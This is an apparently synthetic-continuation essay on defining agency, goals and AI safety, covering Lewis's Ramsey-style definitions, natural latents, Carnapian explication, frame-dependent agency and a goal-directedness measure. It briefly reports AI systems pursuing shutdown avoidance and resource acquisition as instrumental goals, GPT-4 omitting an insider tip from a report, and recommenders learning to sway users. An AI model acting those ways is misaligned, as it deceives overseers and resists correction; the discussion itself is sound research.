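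A problem for this view is that people may want to explain different things. A transferable proton seems to be enough to explain why vinegar turns litmus red, but it doesn't explain why boron trifluoride reacts with ammonia. Similarly, to explain why users came to believe something false, a researcher may only need to know what an AI system told them. To predict what it will tell them next week, she may need to know what process inside it produced the falsehood, and only experiments can show whether different falsehoods have a common mechanism. Also, even if one property explains gold's other properties, it doesn't follow that nothing could be gold without it.

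### Defining three words at once

"Agent", "belief" and "goal" are hard to define one at a time, because people tend to explain each of them by the others. The philosopher David Lewis (not the chemist) described a way out of such circles in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), using an idea of Frank Ramsey's. It begins with a theory that contains the words. A toy theory might have three sentences:

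1. An agent has beliefs and goals, and nothing else has either.
2. A system's beliefs change with its surroundings, but its goals do not.
3. A system's beliefs and goals together cause what it does.

We then replace the three words with variables:

1. An X has Ys and Zs, and nothing else has either.
2. A system's Ys change with its surroundings, but its Zs do not.
3. A system's Ys and Zs together cause what it does.

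Let T(X, Y, Z) stand for these three sentences joined by "and". Ramsey's method restates the theory as the claim that there are an X, a Y and a Z of which all three sentences are true: ∃X ∃Y ∃Z T(X, Y, Z). The restated theory uses only words we already understood, such as "system", "surroundings" and "cause", and not "agent", "belief" or "goal".

Lewis added the requirement that exactly one trio fits. We can then define all three words together:

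A system is an agent if and only if exactly one trio (X, Y, Z) makes T(X, Y, Z) true, and the system is one of the Xs in that trio.

Beliefs are the Ys of the same trio, and goals are the Zs. These definitions are no longer circular because none of them uses any of the three words.

A thermostat seems to be an agent according to the toy theory. The bend of its metal strip changes with the room's temperature, the position of its dial doesn't, and together they switch the heating on or off. The bend would be a belief and the dial's position a goal. Someone who finds this absurd can add a fourth sentence to the theory, saying that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The thermostat on its own then no longer qualifies, for the same reason it failed Kenton and colleagues' definition.

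The two possibilities this report began with are compatible. "Agent" can have a necessary and sufficient condition even if the features in it are there only because a theory uses them. People who disagree about the thermostat may be disagreeing about whether to accept the fourth sentence. That disagreement can be worth having, for example if the longer theory better predicts what a system will do after someone changes its environment.

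One difficulty with this method is that a theory is rarely true in every detail. Lewis therefore allowed its terms to name whatever fits the theory best, provided the fit is close enough. "Phlogiston", the word for the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, names nothing because nothing fits the theory closely enough.

The requirement that only one trio fits is harder to meet. Suppose that X, Y and Z can be any collections, and that some trio containing thermostats fits the toy theory. If we remove the thermostats built on a Tuesday, along with their states, what remains fits equally well. To prevent this, we have to restrict the variables to reasonably natural groupings. Lewis argued in later work that some properties are more natural than others. But then we need to know which groupings are natural, and that is the sort of question the method was supposed to help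 us answer.

### When good theories classify differently

John Dupré argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that there are many legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds, and that these often cut across each other. One of his examples is the lily family, which botanists at the time took to include onions and garlic. A cook has no use for a group that contains both garlic and garden lilies, but neither the cook nor the botanist is mistaken.

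This disagreement is more serious than the one about acids, if Thyssen is right that one class of acids contains the other. The cook's vegetables and the botanist's lily family overlap, but neither contains the other. If agency is like this, a biologist and an engineer could have successful theories that apply the word "agent" to classes that only partly overlap. Lewis's method would give each of them a correct definition, but we couldn't use it to choose between the two.

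### What observers with different models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a partial reply. They prove that under certain conditions, two observers who explain the world differently must nevertheless share a concept. Call the observers Alice and Bob. Both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them, but each uses a different hidden variable, or "latent", to explain how the two are connected. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

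- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can estimate the temperature very accurately from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once we know it, learning the exact state of one portion gives us almost no more information about another portion some distance away.

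A simpler case meets the conditions exactly. Someone tosses a coin out of sight and writes the result on two cards. She then rolls a die separately for each card and writes the number on it, so the cards might read "heads, 4" and "heads, 1". The coin's result is a natural latent because you can learn it from either card and the cards are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose Alice's latent is the coin's result, which explains why the cards match, while Bob's is everything on the first card. Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows the first card can't learn any more from it. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because he can recover the coin's result by ignoring the die. If they swap latents, Alice's is no longer a function of Bob's, because her "heads, 4" includes a number that can't be worked out from his "heads".

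The general theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

For one direction of the proof, Bob's latent must contain any information common to X₁ and X₂, or it wouldn't fully explain their connection. We can read Alice's natural latent off either observation, so it is common to both, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever he picks, so it must be a function of each, which makes it redundant. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

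The theorem also holds approximately. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

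This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that observers with different models could always end up with unrelated concepts. It is less effective against Dupré because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on which two things they are observing, whereas the cook attends to flavour and the botanist to flowers and seeds. The same difficulty arises for "agent" if, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* claims, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which boundary and variables we choose first.

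A natural latent may also not exist. Let X₁ be the result of a fair coin toss, and let X₂ be a copy that is wrong one time in ten. Knowing one doesn't let us work out anything about the other with certainty, so only a constant could satisfy redundancy exactly, and a constant doesn't explain why X₁ and X₂ usually match.

We could apply the theorem to agency by dividing a system's behaviour into an earlier and a later period and treating its goal as the latent. A chess program's goal of winning might be clear from either period. But the two periods would probably also share a style of play, such as a preference for certain openings. The goal of winning doesn't explain that shared style, so the goal alone would fail mediation.

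Even a natural latent wouldn't necessarily define a class. Temperature, for example, is a natural latent, but it doesn't determine where "hot" begins. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* mentions the related question of what makes different red things instances of redness, but presents only the mathematics and leaves its connection to that question for later.

### Whether artefacts have essences

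AI systems are artefacts, unlike gold and water, which exist in nature. Similarity alone doesn't make artefacts a natural kind, as *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* illustrates with a factory that turns out perfect copies of something. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts to AI systems. A natural thing contains the source of its characteristic changes, as an acorn contains the source of its growth into an oak. A bed, as a bed, has no such source, and it burns only because it is wood. Its purpose, to be slept on, comes from its makers and users. Fourie argues that people likewise impose ends on AI systems through design, training and deployment.

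On this view, an artefact has no inner nature like an oak's, but it may still need certain features to serve its end. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity. For example, a bed has to be stable and roughly level, although nothing about wood requires it to be either.

Fourie uses the idea to explain instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with many final goals. If designers reward a system for long-term planning and then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for what the system is supposed to achieve, even if nobody asked for it. Other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when separate causes happen to combine, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market and meets someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals and not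 expect to remove them like software bugs.

"Necessary" seems too strong for most of these cases. A house needs walls, but they needn't be brick, and a system can often finish its task with the resources it already has. More resources would usually help, but that doesn't make them necessary. Fourie also suggests that developers could shorten a system's planning horizon so that it has less need for resources or self-preservation. If that works, instrumental goals depend on a particular combination of end, horizon and environment. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that some pursuit of instrumental goals is constitutive of complex goal-directed artefacts.

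An artefact's function can still supply an Aristotelian definition, as in "a bed is a piece of furniture for sleeping on", although the difference comes from people and not from the wood. It is less clear which function should define an AI system. Fourie observes that a system's end in training may differ from its end in deployment, and that both may differ from what its users or the institution running it want. A developer and a user could define the same system by different functions without either being wrong about the function they had in mind.

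## Definitions made to serve a purpose

If a feature can belong in a definition because some purpose requires it, we can choose the purpose first and then write a definition to serve it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed this into a method called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular kind of work. People can keep using the old concept elsewhere.

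### Carnap's four tests

One of Carnap's examples is "fish". As Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the everyday concept suits fishmongers, but biologists replaced it with what Carnap calls "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. The new concept excludes whales, which had counted as fish.

An explication has two steps. The first is to clarify, with examples and informal explanations, which use of the old word the new concept will replace. The second is to give explicit rules for the new concept.

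The first step, separating a term's different meanings, can resolve much of the confusion about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes how he separated two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Evidence E might make a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold. Or it might only make H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If the threshold is 50%, a medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap answered that some of these assumptions are about the first sense and others are about the second.

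Carnap gave four tests for the new concept:

- Similarity: we can use it in most of the cases where we used the old one.
- Exactness: it has explicit rules of use, which connect it to other well-defined concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps us to state general laws or prove theorems.
- Simplicity: its rules, and the laws that contain it, are simple. This test mostly serves to choose between concepts that do well on the other three.

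Each test is a matter of degree, so a concept can have several good replacements, none of which is the single correct one.

An explication can still supply necessary and sufficient conditions, but for the new concept rather than the old one. *Explication Defended* (Maher, 2007) points out that such a definition can't be wrong, because it stipulates what the new term means, much as a statute may define a word for its own purposes. Someone who objects that "fish" used to include whales has shown that the new concept is less similar to the old one, which Carnap allows. But an explication can fail if its author confused two uses of the old word, or if the new concept is too different from the old one to be used in its place.

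### The definition of "planet"

Astronomers had no accepted definition of "planet" when they discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, so they couldn't say whether they had found a tenth planet. In August 2006, the members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted for a definition. According to the IAU (2006), a planet is a celestial body that

- orbits the Sun;
- has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape;
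- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition. It is a "dwarf planet", a nearly round body that orbits the Sun, isn't a satellite and hasn't cleared its neighbourhood. The IAU made Pluto the prototype of a new category within the dwarf planets.

The definition does fairly well on similarity, since it keeps eight of the nine bodies that everyone had called planets. It is more exact than having no definition, though the third condition doesn't say how clear a neighbourhood has to be, and the IAU promised a procedure for deciding borderline cases of dwarf planets. A definition without the third condition would be simpler and would keep Pluto, but it would also count Eris as a planet, along with any other round body that shares its orbit with many neighbours.

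Fruitfulness is harder to judge. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, observes that the definition seems to have been fruitful because it gave astronomers a standard classification, not because it appears in any laws. He suggests calling a concept fruitful if it serves the aims for which people introduced it. This is more sensible than expecting every science to have laws, but people with different aims can then disagree about whether a concept is fruitful. *Planets, pluralism and conceptual lineage* (2016) argues that the word "planet" covers two or more concepts, each scientifically useful. Someone who studies the interiors of round bodies may not care what else shares their orbits, while someone who studies how the Solar System formed may care a great deal.

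The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the IAU's 2006 definition of "planet" a "largely unproblematic" explication. At the time, however, the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) answered "Definitely no" when asked whether all planetary scientists agreed, and reported that some were protesting how the IAU had written the resolutions and held the vote.

### What should "AI safety" cover?

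Conceptual engineering is the broader project of evaluating and improving our concepts. In Brun's terms, explication is the part that aims at better theories. Other conceptual engineers have practical aims. Sally Haslanger and other feminist philosophers have asked what purposes our concepts of gender ought to serve, and have proposed new concepts to serve those purposes better.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, apply this method to the name of a research field. They want the concept of AI safety to serve two purposes: explaining what unites the research everyone already counts as AI safety, and helping to reduce the harms AI systems cause. The first purpose limits how far they can depart from ordinary usage, because a concept that strayed too far would be about something else.

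In "What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?", Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare it with two narrower conceptions that they find in how researchers talk and act. The first limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the second treats the field as a branch of safety engineering.

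On the first purpose, they argue that the catastrophic conception would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's central work. Researchers who study why models fail on unusual inputs, or how models work internally, mostly experiment on present systems, and their methods aren't specific to catastrophes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. The engineering conception would instead exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. And if we broadened the field beyond harm reduction, it would be hard to say what its work had in common.

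On the second purpose, they argue that a narrow definition leads people to neglect useful work. Two teams might run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only the team that describes its results as relevant to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety. The other team might then lose funding, or governments might not consult it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept the surprising consequences that research on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation counts as AI safety research, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also accept that some work on the ethics of AI falls outside the field because it isn't about reducing harm, such as work on whether the power AI systems exercise is legitimate, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible.

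They consider the objection that a broader field might give less priority to preventing catastrophes. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did, though they suspect it doesn't.

  

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare ranking projects by how much harm they prevent with ranking them the same way under an extra restriction. If those were the only options, the objection would be weak, because the unrestricted ranking is bound to look better if the people doing the ranking can judge which projects prevent the most harm. Redefining "AI safety" wouldn't give them that ability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, so funders in a broad field might prefer it even when it prevents less harm. A narrow field could protect work whose benefits are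 harder to measure. Which definition would lead to less harm depends on how funders and governments would behave, and the paper offers no data on that.

### Goal-directedness, forwards and backwards

Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, have disagreed about whether a definition of "goal-directedness" should start from a purpose. A forward approach starts with intuitions about which things pursue goals and looks for a definition that fits them. A backward approach starts with the risk that advanced AI systems will pursue goals that harm people, and looks for the property of those systems that would explain the risk.

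A defender of the forward approach expected to find a basic concept, close to human goal-directedness, that researchers could adapt to AI safety. He cited the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who starts with the core idea of a concept such as causation and adjusts it to fit a particular problem, even if the result looks odd in ordinary language.

A critic asked which intuitions the forward approach would use. Researchers who relied only on intuitions about people would probably miss important ideas, but if they consulted intuitions about superintelligent machines, they would already be close to working backward from the risk. He also thought we shouldn't expect a fundamental definition of agency, just as we shouldn't expect one for tables or democracy. He proposed treating agency as a loose cluster of traits and asking which ones are most useful to include. Researchers could look for traits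 that make a system much more dangerous but only slightly more capable, and design training that prevents them.

The defender conceded that the distinction between the two approaches now seemed shaky. But he thought nobody yet understood the traits well enough to design such training, and that finding the basic concept first was still the more efficient way to reach that understanding.

The critic's proposal would hold even if agency had a fundamental definition, because the traits that make AI systems dangerous might be different from the ones in that definition. But if the backward approach defines "goal-directed" as "having whatever makes AI systems dangerous", then goal-directed systems are dangerous only "by definition", the kind of argument that Yudkowsky warned against. To avoid this, researchers have to describe the traits without mentioning danger, for example as making long-term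 plans, and then find out whether systems with those traits are dangerous. Anyone who proposes a formal measure of goal-directedness also has to choose whether to start from a fundamental definition or from the traits that make AI systems dangerous.

### Dirty concepts

Sometimes a researcher uses one concept in the introduction to a paper and another in the experiment. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses* (2023) summarises a talk in which Javier Gomez-Lavin argued that this happens in research on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Cognitive scientists often build loaded ideas, such as volition, into the concept, but the same papers often measure something much more specific. If working memory includes volition, it starts to cover all of cognition and no longer explains much as a distinct mechanism. Gomez-Lavin calls such concepts "dirty" because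 they conceal assumptions.

The post argues that AI alignment research has the same problem, and its main example is "agency". Researchers may mean the technical notion from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or the notion from biology or from the philosophy of mind. The post also lists deception, goals and alignment itself as dirty concepts.

Gomez-Lavin proposes that researchers state a working definition whenever they use one of these words, and that they collect the operational definitions already in use into an explicit map, or ontology. He doesn't want them to give up the words or to agree on a single definition of each. One reader commented that papers should also specify which implications of a word they rely on. Another pointed out that "ontology" also has several meanings.

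Working definitions make it easier to notice when an argument changes the meaning of a word halfway through. They don't tell us which definition to use. Suppose one team finds that a model is an agent in the reinforcement-learning sense and another finds that it isn't one in the philosophical sense. Comparing their definitions shows that the teams don't disagree, but someone deciding whether to restrict the model still needs to know which sense matters for that decision.

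### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving a philosophical problem about the ordinary concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say only Jessica or only Luke is mistaken, so it seems the plate can't really be either. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", which we measure with a thermometer, the puzzle disappears, because people can be wrong about a temperature. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original argument, or why it seemed convincing.

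Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. If a bacteriologist cuts her samples with a microtome, an instrument for making very thin slices, nobody would accuse her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher answers that this is only because her problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson had in mind someone who wants to understand ordinary language itself.

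Maher has a better reply, which is that a result about the new concept can be evidence about the old one. His example is Jean Nicod's claim that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when we find something that is both F and G. The new concept helped Maher in three ways:

- When he tried to state the claim exactly, he saw that it was incomplete, because the answer depends on what other evidence we have.
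- He proved that the claim is false for his exact concept of confirmation when there is no other evidence. Since he had argued that this concept matched the ordinary one in other cases, he had some reason to think it matched here too.
- He translated the proof back into ordinary terms, and it still made sense.

Maher agrees with Strawson that the proof alone doesn't settle the original question. Pinder adds that this kind of argument works only if we keep the old concept alongside the new one, since we have to compare them. On his account, Strawson's objection is strongest when someone discards the concept that raised the problem and can't state the problem with its replacement. It doesn't apply to the astronomers, who wanted a classification and weren't puzzled by the everyday concept of a planet.

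Experiments can help with the comparison. Pinder describes one by Jonah Schupbach, who wanted to know whether a formula matches people's judgements of how well a hypothesis h explains some evidence e:

(P(h | e) − P(h | not e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | not e))

If h has a probability of 0.6 given the evidence and 0.2 given its absence, the formula gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Schupbach compared this formula with others in an experiment where participants watched someone draw balls from one of two urns and judged how well each urn would explain the draws. This formula came closest to their judgements on average.

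### When a safety result changes the subject

Strawson's objection matters in practice when people worry about one thing and test for another. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) discusses a case from lending. One way to define fairness for an automated lender is demographic parity, which requires it to approve the same proportion of applicants from each group. Liu and colleagues simulated the long-term effects and found that a lender that met this requirement could harm the disadvantaged group by giving its members many loans they couldn't afford. In a substantial number of simulations, the damage from defaults outweighed the benefit of the extra loans.

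For example, suppose 60 out of every 100 applicants in one group can repay a loan, but only 30 out of every 100 in the other. If the lender approves 60 out of every 100 in each group, it satisfies demographic parity exactly, but at least 30 of those 60 borrowers in the second group will default. A proof that the lender satisfies the definition would be correct, but it wouldn't reassure anyone worried about that group.

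Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend first asking what the concept of fairness is for in a given setting, then choosing a metric that serves that function. In the lending case, the disparity in defaults didn't occur when the lender instead equalised false positive rates, so that among people who couldn't repay a loan, the same proportion in each group got one.

The same thing could happen with deception. Suppose a developer defines deception as asserting something the model internally represents as false, and shows that its model never does this. The model could still mislead people by leaving things out, as GPT-4 did when it omitted the insider tip from its report. Maher's second kind of evidence would also be weaker than usual, because even if the definition had matched people's judgements about earlier models, a new model trained to satisfy it may mislead people in ways the definition doesn't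 cover.

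## Proposed definitions of agency, tested on cases and in mathematics

One widely used definition of agency comes from *Defining agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. As *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* presents it, a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and lacks agency if it fails any of them:

- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- Source of action: the system produces its own actions, and its surroundings don't simply push it around.
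- Normativity: the system has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its surroundings.
- Adaptivity: the system adjusts what it does to what it senses, in the light of those goals.

These conditions are meant to be necessary and sufficient, so we can test them on the thermostat. It has a clear boundary, its plastic case. It opens and closes a switch, but a change in room temperature triggers each action. It has a set point, but the occupant chose it. Its actions depend on what it senses, but it always follows the same rule. The thermostat therefore meets all four conditions on a lenient reading and fails the last three on a strict one.

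The original conditions for agency seem to support the strict reading. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) lists three: the system must draw its own boundary rather than have an observer draw it, its norms must come from what it needs to go on existing, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment. A bacterium seems to qualify, since it maintains its own membrane and dies if it can't feed itself. A thermostat doesn't seem to qualify, because a factory made its case and a cold room does it no harm. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models aren't agents.

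### Dependence on a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that disagreements like the one over the thermostat are unavoidable, because applying any of the four conditions requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. These choices together make up the reference frame.

To treat a system as an individual, we have to choose where to draw the boundary between it and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. If he is using it to feel his way through a dark room, it makes sense to count the stick as part of him, but not if he is about to throw it away. The same problem arises for a program that uses a neural network to learn from rewards. We could count the whole network as part of the program, or only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. Jiang showed in 2019 that the program's best policy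 can depend on which boundary we choose.

One response is to find the boundary mathematically. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes all the other parts more probable. Living things fit this definition because partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. As Biehl points out, soap bubbles fit it too, so being an entity isn't sufficient for being an agent. Biehl also defines action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals. The method also requires someone to choose the variables that describe the world before the calculation can start.

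Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on a choice of causal variables. A bird is the source of its wing movements, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. To decide less obvious cases, researchers build a causal model, which is a set of variables and the causal links between them. A model of a situation may contain an agent with one set of variables but not with another.

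Goals are probably the most difficult condition, because we can attribute them even to simple objects. We can say that a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20°C whatever happens has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises in mathematics when we try to infer a system's goal by finding a reward function that its behaviour maximises. A function that gives zero reward for everything always fits, because every behaviour maximises it. To exclude such trivial answers, researchers add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, but the goal they find then depends on that principle.

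Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count as adapting. Some systems follow a fixed rule that assigns one action to each possible input. If any change of action counts, such a system adapts whenever a new input changes its action. If only a change in the rule counts, it never adapts.

The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves to later work a rigorous definition of reference frames and a proof that agency depends on them. These gaps matter because some of the paper's claims are weaker than its conclusion. For example, it claims only that two plausible sets of variables lead, in some cases, to different verdicts on the source of action. This doesn't show that the verdict on a person or a stone depends on the variables, and it is hard to think of a reasonable frame in which a person isn't an agent. The paper also calls the choice of frame arbitrary,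 but it wouldn't be arbitrary if we could choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain what a system does, as the paper suggests we might.

A defender of the original 2009 conditions can also reply that a bacterium's boundary doesn't depend on an observer, because the bacterium makes it. This helps with the bacterium, but we may still have to choose between several living boundaries. For example, a liver cell maintains its own membrane, and the person it belongs to also maintains a boundary, in a way.

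### Is agency only a matter of perspective?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects the view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference. It argues that agency would then be a property of the perspective rather than the system, and so couldn't be an objective feature of anything.

Agency could depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion, as speed does. A passenger who walks along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but once we choose a frame, there is a fact about how fast she is going. The comparison isn't perfect, since physicists also have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Without an exact definition of a frame, there are no such rules for agency.

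The paper proposes a necessary condition for agency that is supposed to concern only the system. It sorts systems by how they process information:

- Class I systems react to their input and have no memory. The output is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I(t) is the input at time t, α(t) is a scaling factor that doesn't depend on the input, and ε(t) is random error.
- Class II systems can transform the input in more complicated ways and can have a memory, but the transformation T stays the same. The output is R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
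- In Class III systems, the transformation itself changes as a result of the system's own earlier activity.

The paper says that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but doesn't claim that this is sufficient. An animal that learns from the results of its actions meets this condition. An on/off thermostat doesn't, although the paper puts it in Class I in one part and Class II in another.

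The boundary between Class II and Class III also seems to depend on a choice. During training, a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) change in response to its errors. If we count the weights as part of the transformation, the transformation changes and the network is in Class III. But the weights change according to a fixed update rule, so we could instead count them as part of the network's memory. Then one unchanging transformation takes in the input and the memory, and the network is in Class II. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* describes the same choice for adaptivity. The condition may still be useful for excluding simple devices, whose class is the same under most reasonable choices.

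### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed choosing between descriptions of a system by how useful they are. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict that a thermostat will switch on the heating because a metal strip inside it bends as it cools. From the design stance, we predict this because the thermostat was designed to do so below the set point. From the intentional stance, we predict it because we treat the thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20°C and believing that the room is colder than that.

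According to Dennett, we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. It helps a great deal with people but hardly at all with a thermostat, because we can already make the same predictions from how the thermostat was designed to work (the "design stance"). If someone wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain, we can predict that she will take an umbrella, which nobody could predict from the positions of her molecules.

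This approach explains why people disagree about thermostats but not about each other. But usefulness depends on who is making the predictions. Someone who could calculate the movement of every molecule would have no use for the intentional stance, but it would be odd to conclude that her world contains no agents. Another difficulty is that two different goals may predict a system's behaviour equally well. Researchers who turn Dennett's idea into a formal definition must therefore specify which predictions to compare and which goals to consider.

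*Agents and Devices* proposes to define agency by comparing how simply we can describe a system with and without a goal. Kenton and colleagues make two objections to this method. First, when a system has only two possible behaviours, its behaviour already has a short description, so mentioning a goal can't make it shorter. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, and a system can do exactly the right thing by accident, as when a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

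### Adaptation to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price. The definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

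They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side with a probability of 0.25. There is a piece of cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

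0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the probability is only 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese will choose right.

Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. After enough trials to notice the change, the mouse should start to choose left. She could instead make the ice more slippery, so that three times out of four the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose. If the cheese is still usually on the right, the mouse should again choose left, because it will usually slip to the right. A mouse that switches in these cases is adapting to the consequences of its choices.

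Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. If it stops adjusting to the ice when the experimenter gives it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter should also test the mouse when its choice has no effect on anything. If its behaviour still changes whenever she moves the cheese, something other than the consequences of its choice must be causing the change.

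The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes in her model. If she leaves out the cheese, the same procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. If she leaves out the mouse's choice, the procedure treats its position as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different goals, since the critic tries to predict accurately and the actor tries to follow the critic's predictions. In a coarser model, the whole program is a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as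 accurate. A third model, which treats only the critic as an agent, would be a mistake, because it implies that the program isn't trying to influence its reward.

Mistakes like this can affect judgements about safety. Systems that recommend content may push people towards extreme views, because it is easier to predict what people with extreme views will click on. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. They thought the system would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from data about past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, so the model would predict different clicks and the system would learn to make other recommendations. By their test, the system would therefore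 be trying to influence people, because it would adapt to the way its recommendations influence them.

Their definition also has the surprising consequence that a program that has stopped learning isn't an agent by itself, because it generally won't change its policy when its actions begin to have different effects. As with the thermostat and its designers, the agent is the program together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

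Language models complicate this. Suppose we tell a model in its prompt that a button which used to save a file now deletes it. The model may stop pressing the button, although its weights stay fixed. It is then adapting to a change in the effects of its actions, so it seems to qualify as an agent without its training process. Whether it qualifies may depend on how we inform it of the change, since neither a model nor a person can respond to a change they have no way of detecting.

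### Measuring goal-directedness

The definition above gives a yes-or-no answer, but MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that comes in degrees. Following Dennett, they ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

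To calculate it, we first choose a goal, in the form of a utility function U that assigns a number to each outcome. We then need to know what pursuing this goal would look like. A system might pursue the goal badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a system could achieve. For each one, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects, so as not to assume anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. Finally, they measure how well the best of these policies predicts the choices that the system really makes. The formula is

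MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

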